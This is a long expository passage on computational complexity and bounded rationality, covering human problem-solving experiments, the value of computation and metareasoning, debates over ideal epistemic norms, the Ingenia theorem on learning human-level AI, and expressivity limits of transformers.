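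In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested people on the knapsack problem. Twenty participants each attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. They added and removed items on a screen that displayed the total weight and value, and they earned more money the closer they came to the highest possible value. Each problem had 10 to 12 items, according to a later review, *Uncertainty and computational complexity*.

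Participants found the best selection in 37 per cent of attempts, ranging from 3 per cent on the hardest problem to 74 per cent on the easiest. They tried only about 14 selections per attempt, and that many random tries would have succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. On average, they reached 97.4 per cent of the highest possible value, compared with 85.3 per cent for a randomly filled knapsack.

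To measure how hard each problem was, Murawski and Bossaerts started from a simple heuristic that packs the items with the most value per kilogram first. Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kg, and the items are a lamp (6 kg, worth $13) and two radios (each 5 kg, worth $10). The heuristic packs the lamp, which leaves no room for a radio, even though the two radios would fit without the lamp and are worth $20. If someone packs one radio first and then applies the heuristic, it skips the lamp, which no longer fits, and adds the other radio. This problem has a difficulty of 1, because one item has to be chosen correctly before the heuristic can find the best selection.

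Participants succeeded less often as this measure or the number of items rose. Their success didn't depend on how much work dynamic programming would need to solve the problem. That method builds a large table of partial results and needs far more short-term memory than people have. The experiment used only eight problems, so it could not separate these influences very well. In *Not so smart?*, an experiment on "smart" drugs, participants solved 50.3 per cent of knapsack problems, and again did worse when more items had to be chosen before the heuristic worked.

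Participants in the 2016 experiment came closer to the maximum value on the problems they solved less often. A selection can be worth almost as much as the best one but contain quite different items. The payment rule also gave participants little reason to look for the exact answer once they were close. Even so, they usually kept searching long after they stopped making progress.

A measure based on one heuristic may reflect the heuristic more than the problem. Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues therefore used measures that don't depend on a particular method. They turned each task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether some selection of items is worth at least $218 without exceeding the weight limit. The answer is almost always yes when the target is low and almost always no when it is high. The hardest problems tend to lie in between, as they do for random 3-SAT. In 2022 they reported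 that such measures predicted how accurately people solved knapsack, travelling salesman and 3-SAT problems and how long they spent on them.

Franco also took part in a later brain-imaging study, *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, in which participants answered an average of 78 per cent of the knapsack questions correctly. Individual scores ranged from 48 to 95 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. According to *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, recent human studies show that complexity affects effort, response times and performance.

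These results suggest that what makes a problem hard for a computer often makes it hard for a person too. They are weaker evidence that human thinking must be tractable. Twelve items allow only 4,096 selections, so a person could in principle use an exponential method on a problem that size. The larger travelling salesman puzzles are more informative, because people limited their time on them and settled for tours that were good but not always the best.

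A different kind of complexity affects how easily people learn concepts. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested 76 concepts defined by three or four yes-or-no features, and measured the complexity of each by the length of its shortest logical formula. Szymanik and Verbrugge report that this length accounted for half the variation in difficulty. Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so people probably don't find it every time they learn a concept.

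### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of ETH in October 2026 does not affect most of this argument. The proofs that checking consistency, maximising coherence and finding a toolbox are NP-hard do not rely on ETH, and these problems remain intractable if P differs from NP.

Lower bounds on running time that relied on ETH, such as the one about treewidth in Bayesian networks, are no longer supported. ETH also implied that the time needed to remove every conflict by dropping k assumptions must grow exponentially with k. That is false, because a stronger version of the shrinking step leaves at most 2k assumptions, which the new algorithm can handle in subexponential time. The saving is far too small to matter to a brain.

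The refutation of ETH does not contradict the separate assumption that FPT differs from W[1]. The new algorithm doesn't make the manager's problem, or any other W[1]-hard problem, fixed-parameter tractable. But ETH implies the assumption, so theorists have lost one reason to believe it. The assumption is also at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because FPT and W[1] would be the same if P equalled NP, and nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP alone. A psychologist who rejects a theory because it is W[1]-hard for every parameter that is small in practice is therefore relying on a conjecture with less support than it had before October.

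## What should a reasoner with limited time do?

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a problem with the theory of rational choice he had helped develop. A person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Savage asking whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe this would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

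### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon had already proposed a simpler rule in 1955. A person who "satisfices" looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a preset aspiration level. If one pizza in a thousand is good enough, the brain that needed four months to find the best of a billion would find a good enough one in about ten seconds.

How well satisficing works depends heavily on where the person sets the aspiration level. Suppose every option is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and looking at another one subtracts one point. The best aspiration level is then about 86. Someone who already has an option worth 86 has a 14 per cent chance of finding a better one on the next look, by about 7 points on average, so the expected gain is about one point, the same as the point lost by looking. In this case satisficing is the best policy available,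 although Simon at first thought of it as what people do because they "have not the wits to maximize".

Simon's satisficing rule doesn't always make a problem easier. Any assignment that meets the constraints solves a SAT problem, yet SAT is still NP-hard. Satisficing saves time when acceptable options are common, or when the person can lower the aspiration level after a long search.

Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality requires an agent to draw some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them, but not necessarily all. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe this as a lower bound on the reasoning powers of a rational agent. The standard is useful for deciding whether a creature has beliefs at all, but it doesn't help a creature that easily meets it choose which beliefs to check next.

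Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge a rule by how well it fits the surroundings in which people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. A quick rule can beat a complicated one. The psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Only two of the thirty happy couples fought more often than they made love, while all twelve unhappy couples did. A statistician could instead estimate the best weight for each factor, but estimates from a small sample partly reflect chance features of that sample. Later studies found that counting the factors for and against often predicts new cases better than using estimated weights.

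This argument for simple rules would hold even if thinking took no time. It applies only where the rules suit the environment, and a newcomer may not know whether they do. Rich and colleagues showed that finding a good set of rules can also be intractable.

### The value of a computation

The mathematician I. J. Good kept the aim of maximising expected utility but counted the time and effort of thinking as a loss of utility. He later named this "type II" rationality. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the mathematics of this approach to Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information, which James Matheson applied to computation two years later. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then used the theory to control the search of a program that played the board game Othello.

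For a single step of thinking, the formula is:

value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action chosen without it − cost of the time it takes

A computation that can't change the reasoner's action has negative value, because it still takes time. The reasoner runs the computation with the highest value, recalculates the values, and repeats this until none is positive, then acts.

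Suppose the submarine team is about to launch, relies on five assumptions, and values its time at $1 a minute. Suppose also that every check is reliable, a fault found before the launch costs nothing to fix, and the losses from separate faults add up. The expected gain from checking an assumption is the probability that it is false multiplied by the loss if it is.

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Expected gain from checking | Minutes to check | Value of the check |
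|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is charged | 20% | $150 | $30 | 2 | $28 |
| The hull is watertight | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | 20 | $80 |
| The camera is connected | 10% | $120 | $12 | 4 | $8 |
| The hull weighs what the label says | 30% | $20 | $6 | 10 | −$4 |
| The motor bearings are sound | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | 45 | −$35 |

The team should make the first three checks and launch. Those checks take 26 minutes and are worth $116 after subtracting the cost of the time, compared with $77 for all five. The hull's weight is the assumption most likely to be false, but it is not worth checking because an error in it would do little harm.

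If nothing can interrupt the team, the order of the three checks doesn't matter. If the organisers might call the robot to the water at any moment, the team should start with the check that has the highest expected gain per minute, which is the battery at $15, followed by the hull at $5 and the camera at $3. Suppose the chance of being called is about 1 per cent each minute. Checking the battery first delays the hull check by two minutes and risks about $2 of its expected gain, while checking the hull first delays the battery check by twenty minutes and risks about $6.

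The ranking can fail under a fixed deadline. With exactly 20 minutes, a team that starts with the battery no longer has time for the hull. It can fit in the camera and the weight, for an expected gain of $48, but the hull check alone would have been worth $100. Choosing the best set of checks for a fixed period is the knapsack problem again.

The ideal procedure would also check the assumptions in combination. Five assumptions form 26 combinations of two or more, and checking them all at five minutes each would take over two hours. By the same formula, a combination is worth checking only if the expected loss from a hidden conflict exceeds $5. To justify a check, the team needs a specific reason to suspect a conflict, such as two parts drawing on the same power supply.

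Looking only one step ahead can be misleading. Suppose the team has two pumps and would cancel the dive only if both were broken. No single check can justify cancelling, so each appears worthless. But checking one pump and then, if it is broken, the other could save the robot. *Learning to select computations* (2017) covers such cases by defining a computation's value as the expected improvement from performing it "and continuing optimally", minus a penalty for the computation used in the whole sequence.

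The result also depends on the estimates. If the chance of faulty bearings were 5 per cent instead of 1, that check would have a value of $5 and be worth making. The team could spend time on better estimates, but it would then have to decide whether that time was well spent.

### Deciding what to think about

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm studied three forms of metareasoning and found that all three are hard in the worst case.

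Their first example is a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. Orders arrive at midnight, and a program can spend the night improving the default routes for any of the cities. With five hours, the company saves most by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second, for a total of 2.5 units. With six hours, it should spend all the time on the third city, which saves 4 units. Deciding whether some division of the time reaches a target saving is NP-complete, even if the company knows exactly how much each hour would save.

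This result is fairly mild, because if the time is a modest number of whole hours, a program can build a table of the best savings for each number of hours, much as it can for the knapsack problem. The problem is also easy if every extra hour on a city saves less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real programs often break this pattern because they spend time setting up before they improve anything.

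In the second problem, the reasoner doesn't know what its thinking will reveal. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig. Gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, while not digging is worth 1. The chance of finding gold is 1/8, and the chances of finding silver and copper are 1/2 each. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each.

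Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which has an expected value of 1.5. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot tests for gold, since copper is worth less than silver and testing for it would be useless. If there is no silver, it tests for copper. This plan raises the expected value to about 2.28. Finding the best first test is NP-hard in general, even when each action has at most one test and can only turn out good, neutral or bad.

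The third problem is choosing questions to find out what situation one is in. A robot at the edge of a floor may be facing a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can climb down a staircase or jump a hole, but a mistake would destroy it, so it must be certain before it acts. If it has time for one test, it should find out whether it is indoors, because no other single test can settle the matter. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land, then choose the next test based on what it hears. In general, deciding whether a good enough plan of questions exists is PSPACE-hard.

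Conitzer and Sandholm don't regard these results as an argument against metareasoning. They assumed a fixed amount of time and left open the case where each minute spent reasoning lowers the value of the result. But if metareasoning takes time, deciding how much of it to do is another problem of the same kind. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the result as "an unbounded nested sequence of ever-costlier reasoning problems". It studies planners whose basic problem can be solved in polynomial time and proves that optimal metareasoning for them can be too, but the extra work is large enough to make the exact method impractical. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same objection to Good's approach, since a reasoner that lowers the value of each option to account for the thinking it requires must also account for the thinking needed to work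 out those reductions.

An endless series of levels can take finite time. If each level took a tenth as long as the one below, the higher levels together would add only 11 per cent to the original work. But higher levels aren't guaranteed to be faster, and the hardness results show that a level can be harder than the one it is meant to control. The practical solution is to stop at a level where a crude rule is good enough, as chess programs do when they use a simple rule to decide how many moves to look ahead.

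A reasoner can also work out its policy once and reuse it. Suppose the submarine team needs half an hour, worth $30, to draw up the table of checks. The table saves $39 per launch compared with checking everything. If the team uses it for a hundred launches, the planning costs 30 cents per launch.

Experience can replace some of this planning. *Learning to select computations* treats the choice of computations as a game. The position is what the program currently believes, each computation is a move that carries a penalty, and the final reward depends on the action the program takes when it stops thinking. The program can practise on many such games and learn to estimate which computation to do next. Training may take a long time, but each later decision is quick. Like other learned policies, this one may do badly on problems unlike those it was trained on.

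### Choosing the program

Good asked which deliberation is best for a particular decision. Russell and Subramanian argued that this was the wrong thing to optimise, because a designer controls the program that produces all the deliberations, not each deliberation separately.

They compared four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, immediately. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds what would have been the right action when it started, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best possible deliberation for each decision, as Good proposed, but ignores the time spent choosing how to deliberate. A bounded-optimal agent runs whichever program earns the highest expected utility on its own machine, in the environments it is likely to face.

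A real machine can always meet the last standard, because its limited memory can hold only finitely many different programs. A machine with eight megabytes can hold any one of 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴. Most of these can't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament rules. The clock is part of the environment, so a program that thinks too long loses games. Its score therefore already reflects the time spent on every level of metareasoning, which ends the regress for the agent.

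The designer still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian did this for simple agents, such as a mail-sorting machine that reads addresses, that choose among ready-made decision methods. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single best method that can finish in time. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program runs the method with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time.

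Suppose the deadline is unknown but equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and an agent with no answer by then scores zero. A quick method takes 2 seconds and its answers score 0.2 on average, a medium one takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The slow method has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its expected score is 0.21, while the medium method's is 0.25. If the quick method's answers scored 0.3 instead of 0.2, the best program would run it first, to have an answer ready, and then run the medium one. This program's expected score would be 0.30, higher than that of any method by itself.

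Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under which a program only has to match the best one when run on a machine faster by a constant factor. Suppose the designer already has a good program for each known deadline. An agent that doesn't know its deadline can run the program designed for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keep the best answer so far. When the deadline comes, the agent has finished a program designed for at least about a quarter of the time that has passed. On a machine four times as fast, it would therefore do as well as an agent that knew the deadline. A factor of four is small enough to be practical, unlike the factors in universal search.

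For anything as complicated as chess, though, nobody knows how to find the bounded-optimal program or recognise it. Bounded optimality moves the hard problem from the agent to its designer, or to evolution. This is an improvement because a designer may have years to prepare for decisions that the agent must make in seconds. The designer also needs to know what the agent will face, since the best program for one set of environments can do poorly in others.

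### One sample and done

Psychologists have used the same reasoning to ask how much people should think before routine decisions. In *One and Done?*, Vul and colleagues worked out how many samples, or imagined situations, an agent should draw before it makes the choice that most of them favor. Each sample makes the choice slightly better but delays the next choice.

If drawing a sample takes as long as acting and mistakes carry no penalty, the agent should choose at random without sampling. If each takes one second, the agent can make 100 random choices between two options in 100 seconds and get about 50 right. With one sample per choice, it has time for only 50 choices and would have to get every one right to match that score.

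Samples are more useful when mistakes do more harm or acting is slow. Suppose a right choice earns $1, a wrong one loses $1, acting takes five seconds and drawing a sample takes one second. The table uses Vul and colleagues' assumption that the probability of one option being right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Samples per choice | Choices in an hour | Share correct | Earnings |
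|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 50% | $0 |
| 1 | 600 | 66.7% | $200 |
| 3 | 450 | 70% | $180 |
| 5 | 360 | 71.4% | $154 |
| 25 | 120 | 74.1% | $58 |

Even with unlimited samples, only 75 per cent of choices would be correct, and the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Agents that stop early once their samples agree need about the same number of samples on average.

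People's answers often look as if they came from very few samples. In one study, participants guessed a cake's total baking time from how long it had already been in the oven. The typical guess matched the best prediction based on real baking times, but individual guesses varied about as much as the baking times themselves, as if each person had thought of only a few cakes.

The result depends on the decisions being small and frequent. A surgeon planning one operation can think for another minute without giving up hundreds of others. The result also assumes that the agent can draw a sample quickly, but sampling is NP-hard for some networks.

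A few samples will usually miss rare disasters. Ten samples have only a 1 per cent chance of including an event with a probability of one in a thousand. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that this may explain why extreme events come to mind so easily, a tendency that psychologists call "availability bias" and usually treat as irrational. A person who can consider only a few possibilities may do well to include the ones that matter most, even though this makes them seem more likely than they are.

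Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach resource rationality. A researcher describes the problem people face, lists the mental operations available to them and the time and effort each one takes, and works out which strategy makes the best use of them. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis. The method has produced good explanations of several apparent errors, but a researcher who chooses the time and effort values after seeing the behaviour can make almost any bias look optimal. The most convincing studies therefore measure those values separately.

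### Does an unattainable ideal still set the standard?

Philosophers disagree about what this implies for the ideal reasoner. One side argues that "ought implies can", so nobody is obliged to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because doing so is impossible. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares thinking with physical action. Nobody is required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and it may be irrational for someone to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even if they could. Similarly, some reasoning is beyond people's abilities, and some is possible but not worth the time.

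Jennifer Carr objects that this principle doesn't identify which limits count. Most people would excuse a thinker for having a small memory, but not for wishful thinking or for overrating their own driving, although these are limitations too. Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* mentions a delusion in which patients deny that one of their limbs belongs to them. In some sense they can't believe otherwise, yet they seem clearly irrational.

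Thorstad replies that the relevant limits are those of a person's cognitive architecture, the parts of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of this architecture, but overconfidence isn't, because the same mind could have weighed the evidence better. This distinction classifies most of Carr's examples as people ordinarily would, although cognitive scientists still disagree about where the architecture ends.

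What a given architecture can do also depends on how much time it has. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) describe people as able to combine only a few facts at once. Their example is an investor, Mr Green, who has to decide in which of two years to sell an asset. Five facts about his income and the tax rules imply that he would pay $160,000 in tax if he sells now and $155,000 if he waits, but hardly anyone could see this at a glance. He can work it out in small steps, each replacing several facts with one intermediate result. If he instead notices that the rate on the gain is the same in both years and concludes that timing doesn't matter, he loses $5,000.

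Akerlof and colleagues aim to explain how people think, and they derive satisficing from this limit instead of assuming that people satisfice. Their example also bears on how people ought to think. Mr Green can't be blamed for failing to see the answer immediately, given his architecture, but he should still spend an hour with pencil and paper if he has reason to expect that it could save him thousands of dollars.

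Carr thinks ideal norms apply to people even though people can't meet them. She compares them to library rules. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock, but if it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because they rely on the same ranking of outcomes and differ only in which circumstances they take as given. Similarly, a thinker ought never to forget evidence, but one who has forgotten some ought to believe what the remaining evidence supports. On her account, ideal norms are those that take no mental limits as given.

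Carr goes further and argues that only the ideal norms are independent of convention. People with limited minds can follow only a small set of rules for drawing conclusions, and many different sets would work equally well. They need to agree on one so that they can trust what others tell them. Suppose someone jumps from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but most people would call it a lucky guess because it isn't among the steps they have learned to accept.

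Thorstad answers that a theory of bounded rationality need not involve conventions. It could require people to use the most accurate methods they can, whatever their neighbours do. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) challenges Carr on different grounds, arguing that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that findings about idealised thinkers also hold in other settings, which requires studying non-ideal thinkers.

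Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that the ideal is worth approximating, because coming closer to it can help even someone who never reaches it. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents whatever happens. If they lower both figures to 55 per cent, the certain loss falls to 10 cents. Their beliefs also become more accurate by a common measure, the sum of the squared errors, which falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains.

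But the direction of the change matters. The same person could become perfectly coherent by deciding that rain is impossible, and if it then rained, the squared errors would add up to 2. Carr likewise warns that getting closer to the ideal may not always be better. It can also be hard to tell how close one is, because checking a large set of probabilities for coherence includes checking whether statements are logically consistent. Getting closer also takes time. If the submarine team checked the hull's weight as well as the three worthwhile assumptions, it would be nearer to the ideal procedure but $4 worse off.

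An ideal can be a standard for judging results without being a set of instructions for reaching them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is arithmetic, where Peano's axioms determine which answers are correct, but nobody would use them to teach children to add. Thorstad (2022) similarly proposes judging an act separately from the deliberation behind it, so that good deliberation can sometimes lead to an irrational act.

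In Savage's bet, then, someone who gives each possible digit of π a probability of 10 per cent and decides not to calculate further may be managing their time well while holding beliefs that fall short of the ideal. Carr can accept both judgements. Thorstad leans towards the stronger view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes people's limits into account, just as there is only one kind of rational action. If that is right, the person who decides not to calculate isn't failing any requirement of rationality.

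## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

A designer who can't work out the best program for a machine can have a computer search for one. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program until it fits a set of examples. For language models, the examples come from an enormous collection of text, much of it written by people. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, presented a proof that no such method can produce human-level AI in a realistic time. They called this result the Ingenia theorem and concluded that technology companies are wrong to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable.

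### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. The engineer can collect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of n bits describes the situation, and another string the behaviour. The engineer must find a program that fits in K bits of memory and responds appropriately to new situations. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

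They made the engineer's job easier than it would be in reality. The examples contain no errors or bias. The engineer can use any learning method, including one that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is certain to exist. The method can fail almost every time, and the program only has to beat random behaviour by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, that margin is one in 10,000. If each situation has two possible responses and only one is appropriate, a program that is right 50.01 per cent of the time would be good enough.

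Van Rooij and colleagues reasoned that if even this version is intractable, the real one must be too. They also allowed all the programs to be fast, so the result does not depend on human thinking being intractable.

### Perfect or no better than chance

The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A source produces strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. For example, a short hidden rule might determine every label, or the source might choose the labels at random.

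The two cases are very different, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. The obstacle is computing time, not data. Suppose k is 1,000 and a perfect program exists. Any program of that size that fits about 70,000 examples will almost certainly predict at least 99 per cent of new labels correctly. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs to try, and Hirahara's result implies that no fast method always finds a good one.

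Van Rooij and colleagues showed that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose a learning method succeeds in one run out of 100, where success means producing a program that is right 51 per cent of the time. The procedure would then work as follows.

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the appropriate behaviour.
2. Run the learning method 500 times on examples from the source.
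3. Test each of the 500 resulting programs on 250,000 new examples.
4. If the best score is above 50.5 per cent, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one run succeeds, and the test reveals it. If none exists, all 500 programs are in effect guessing, and the chance that any of them scores above 50.5 per cent is about one in 7,000. The procedure takes polynomial time if the learning method does. A fast learning method therefore can't exist unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which most theorists doubt. The proof doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the events of October 2026 did not weaken it.

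Van Rooij and colleagues concluded from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They argued that, however impressive it looks, it will behave unlike a person in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds it very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They said the same of single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argued that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

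### The missing link to human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap between the proof and this conclusion. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but step 2 runs it on data from an arbitrary source. A method that learns human behaviour well could fail completely on such data, and the procedure would then give wrong answers. The proof therefore works only if AI-by-Learning means learning from any source. Guerzhoy pointed out that theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn from examples.

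He illustrated the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" leaves every step of the proof unchanged. The proof would then show that no computer can learn to classify these photographs in a realistic time, but a neural network did so in 2012. The same kind of substitution would also show that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. This reasoning is like calling the five-part robot puzzle intractable because SAT is NP-complete.

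Human behaviour is only one source of data, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates this behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its examples and printed that program would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem, provided the program fit in memory. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but NP-hardness does not rule it out.

Guerzhoy described three obstacles to repairing the proof. One is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour. Behaviour has a lot of structure; people's chess moves, for example, mostly follow the rules. A repaired proof would have to show that the problem remains hard despite this structure.

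A proof might avoid a full definition by focusing on a part of human behaviour that is certain to be hard to learn, such as following algorithms. The results of some algorithms are very difficult to predict from examples. But people have small working memories, so they do long calculations on paper, and data that include the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. Without those steps, the problem can become unnatural. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is missing from the data, but this is little evidence about whether a machine could think like a person. Guerzhoy added that if the training data contain computer code for the algorithms people follow, learning them is probably tractable.

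The remaining obstacle to a proof is that every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no bias suits every problem, but a bias can suit a particular problem very well. The network that classified ImageNet looked for the same small features in every part of a picture, which works for photographs. A proof that AGI is unlearnable would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour. Children are evidence that one does, because they learn to behave like the adults around them within about twenty years, and the theorem's premises treat human thinking as a form of computation. However, children start with brains that evolution has shaped, and engineers may never find an equally good starting point.

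These objections also undermine the claim that the theorem gives a lower limit on the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's problem easier by providing perfect data but harder by requiring success on arbitrary sources. Nobody has shown that their version is easier overall than the real problem.

### The reply so far

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only sources of data that a fast program could produce, rather than every imaginable source. Guerzhoy answers that these still include sources quite unlike people, such as one that computes each label with a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

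Van Rooij and Guest restated their position the same year in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the intractability of learning human-level cognition as an established result, and write that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. The main text does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Some of the article's other arguments don't depend on the theorem. In a news item from Radboud University, the researchers point out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain why tides happen. A program that predicted human behaviour perfectly might likewise explain nothing about how people think.

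The Ingenia theorem shows that, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no fast method can learn from every source that a short, fast program could produce, even if the method only has to do slightly better than chance. This refutes the claim that a large enough network with enough data must find any pattern. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But one can forecast that engineers will succeed without assuming they'll have a method that works on every source.

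Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill a hundred characters with letters and spaces. Even if 10⁵⁰ of them were appropriate replies to some question, the probability of typing one at random would be 10⁻⁹³. A chatbot that replied appropriately once in a hundred attempts would beat chance by about one percentage point, a hundred times the margin in the example above. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the standard concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no test at a fixed size can show whether a system meets it. But then we can't use the theorem to predict how systems will perform over the next few decades either.

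### One pass through a transformer

Other limits concern the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every list and can use information from other lists to do so. After the last layer, the model produces one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

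A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so a single pass can't carry out a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They studied transformers that store each number in about log n bits, where n is the length of the input, and proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce one pass. The circuit uses simple gates, including some that check whether most of their inputs are 1, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with n. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. According to *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), the limit holds even at precision far beyond what is practical.

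A shell game with five cups is probably outside this class. The player sees a ball go under one cup, then reads a list of swaps and has to say where the ball ends up. Following the swaps one at a time is easy, but theorists believe that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can find the ball for lists of every length. They haven't proved most such limits. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion that transformers can't compute every polynomial-time function in one pass depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in P require more than a logarithmic amount of memory.

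A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this problem. In the shell game, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so the next pass needs only that position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed such models in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits them with proving that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when allowed a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can carry out any computation, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

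With enough written steps, a transformer faces the same theoretical limits as an ordinary computer. The theorem shows only that suitable numerical settings exist for each problem in P, and training may not find them. It also assumes the text can grow as long as needed, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real models have a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens.

### The cost of a forward pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by counting operations. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, one pass takes roughly N² × d steps. A small Llama model they tested always performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token input, whether the user asked about renewable energy or set an algebra puzzle. They argued that if a task requires more steps than the model performs, the model can't be carrying it out, and any correct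 answer is an accident. Their theorem states that a model given a task requiring on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, will "unavoidably hallucinate". They extended the argument to AI agents, and to agents that check each other's work.

The argument is sound for a model that has to give its whole answer in one pass. But most answers take many passes, and the paper's own examples don't support the broader claim. One is multiplying two matrices. If each has 100 rows and 100 columns, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. The input contains 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million, and the model performs that many operations before it writes the first of the answer's 10,000 entries. Another example is counting the possible sentences of k words from a vocabulary of n. Listing them takes exponential time, but counting them only requires calculating nᵏ.

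Their example of checking is deciding whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every other route would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ steps, but a standard algorithm that reuses partial results needs about 400 million. A machine that performs a billion steps per second would finish in less than half a second. With enough cities, the task becomes intractable for every kind of computer.

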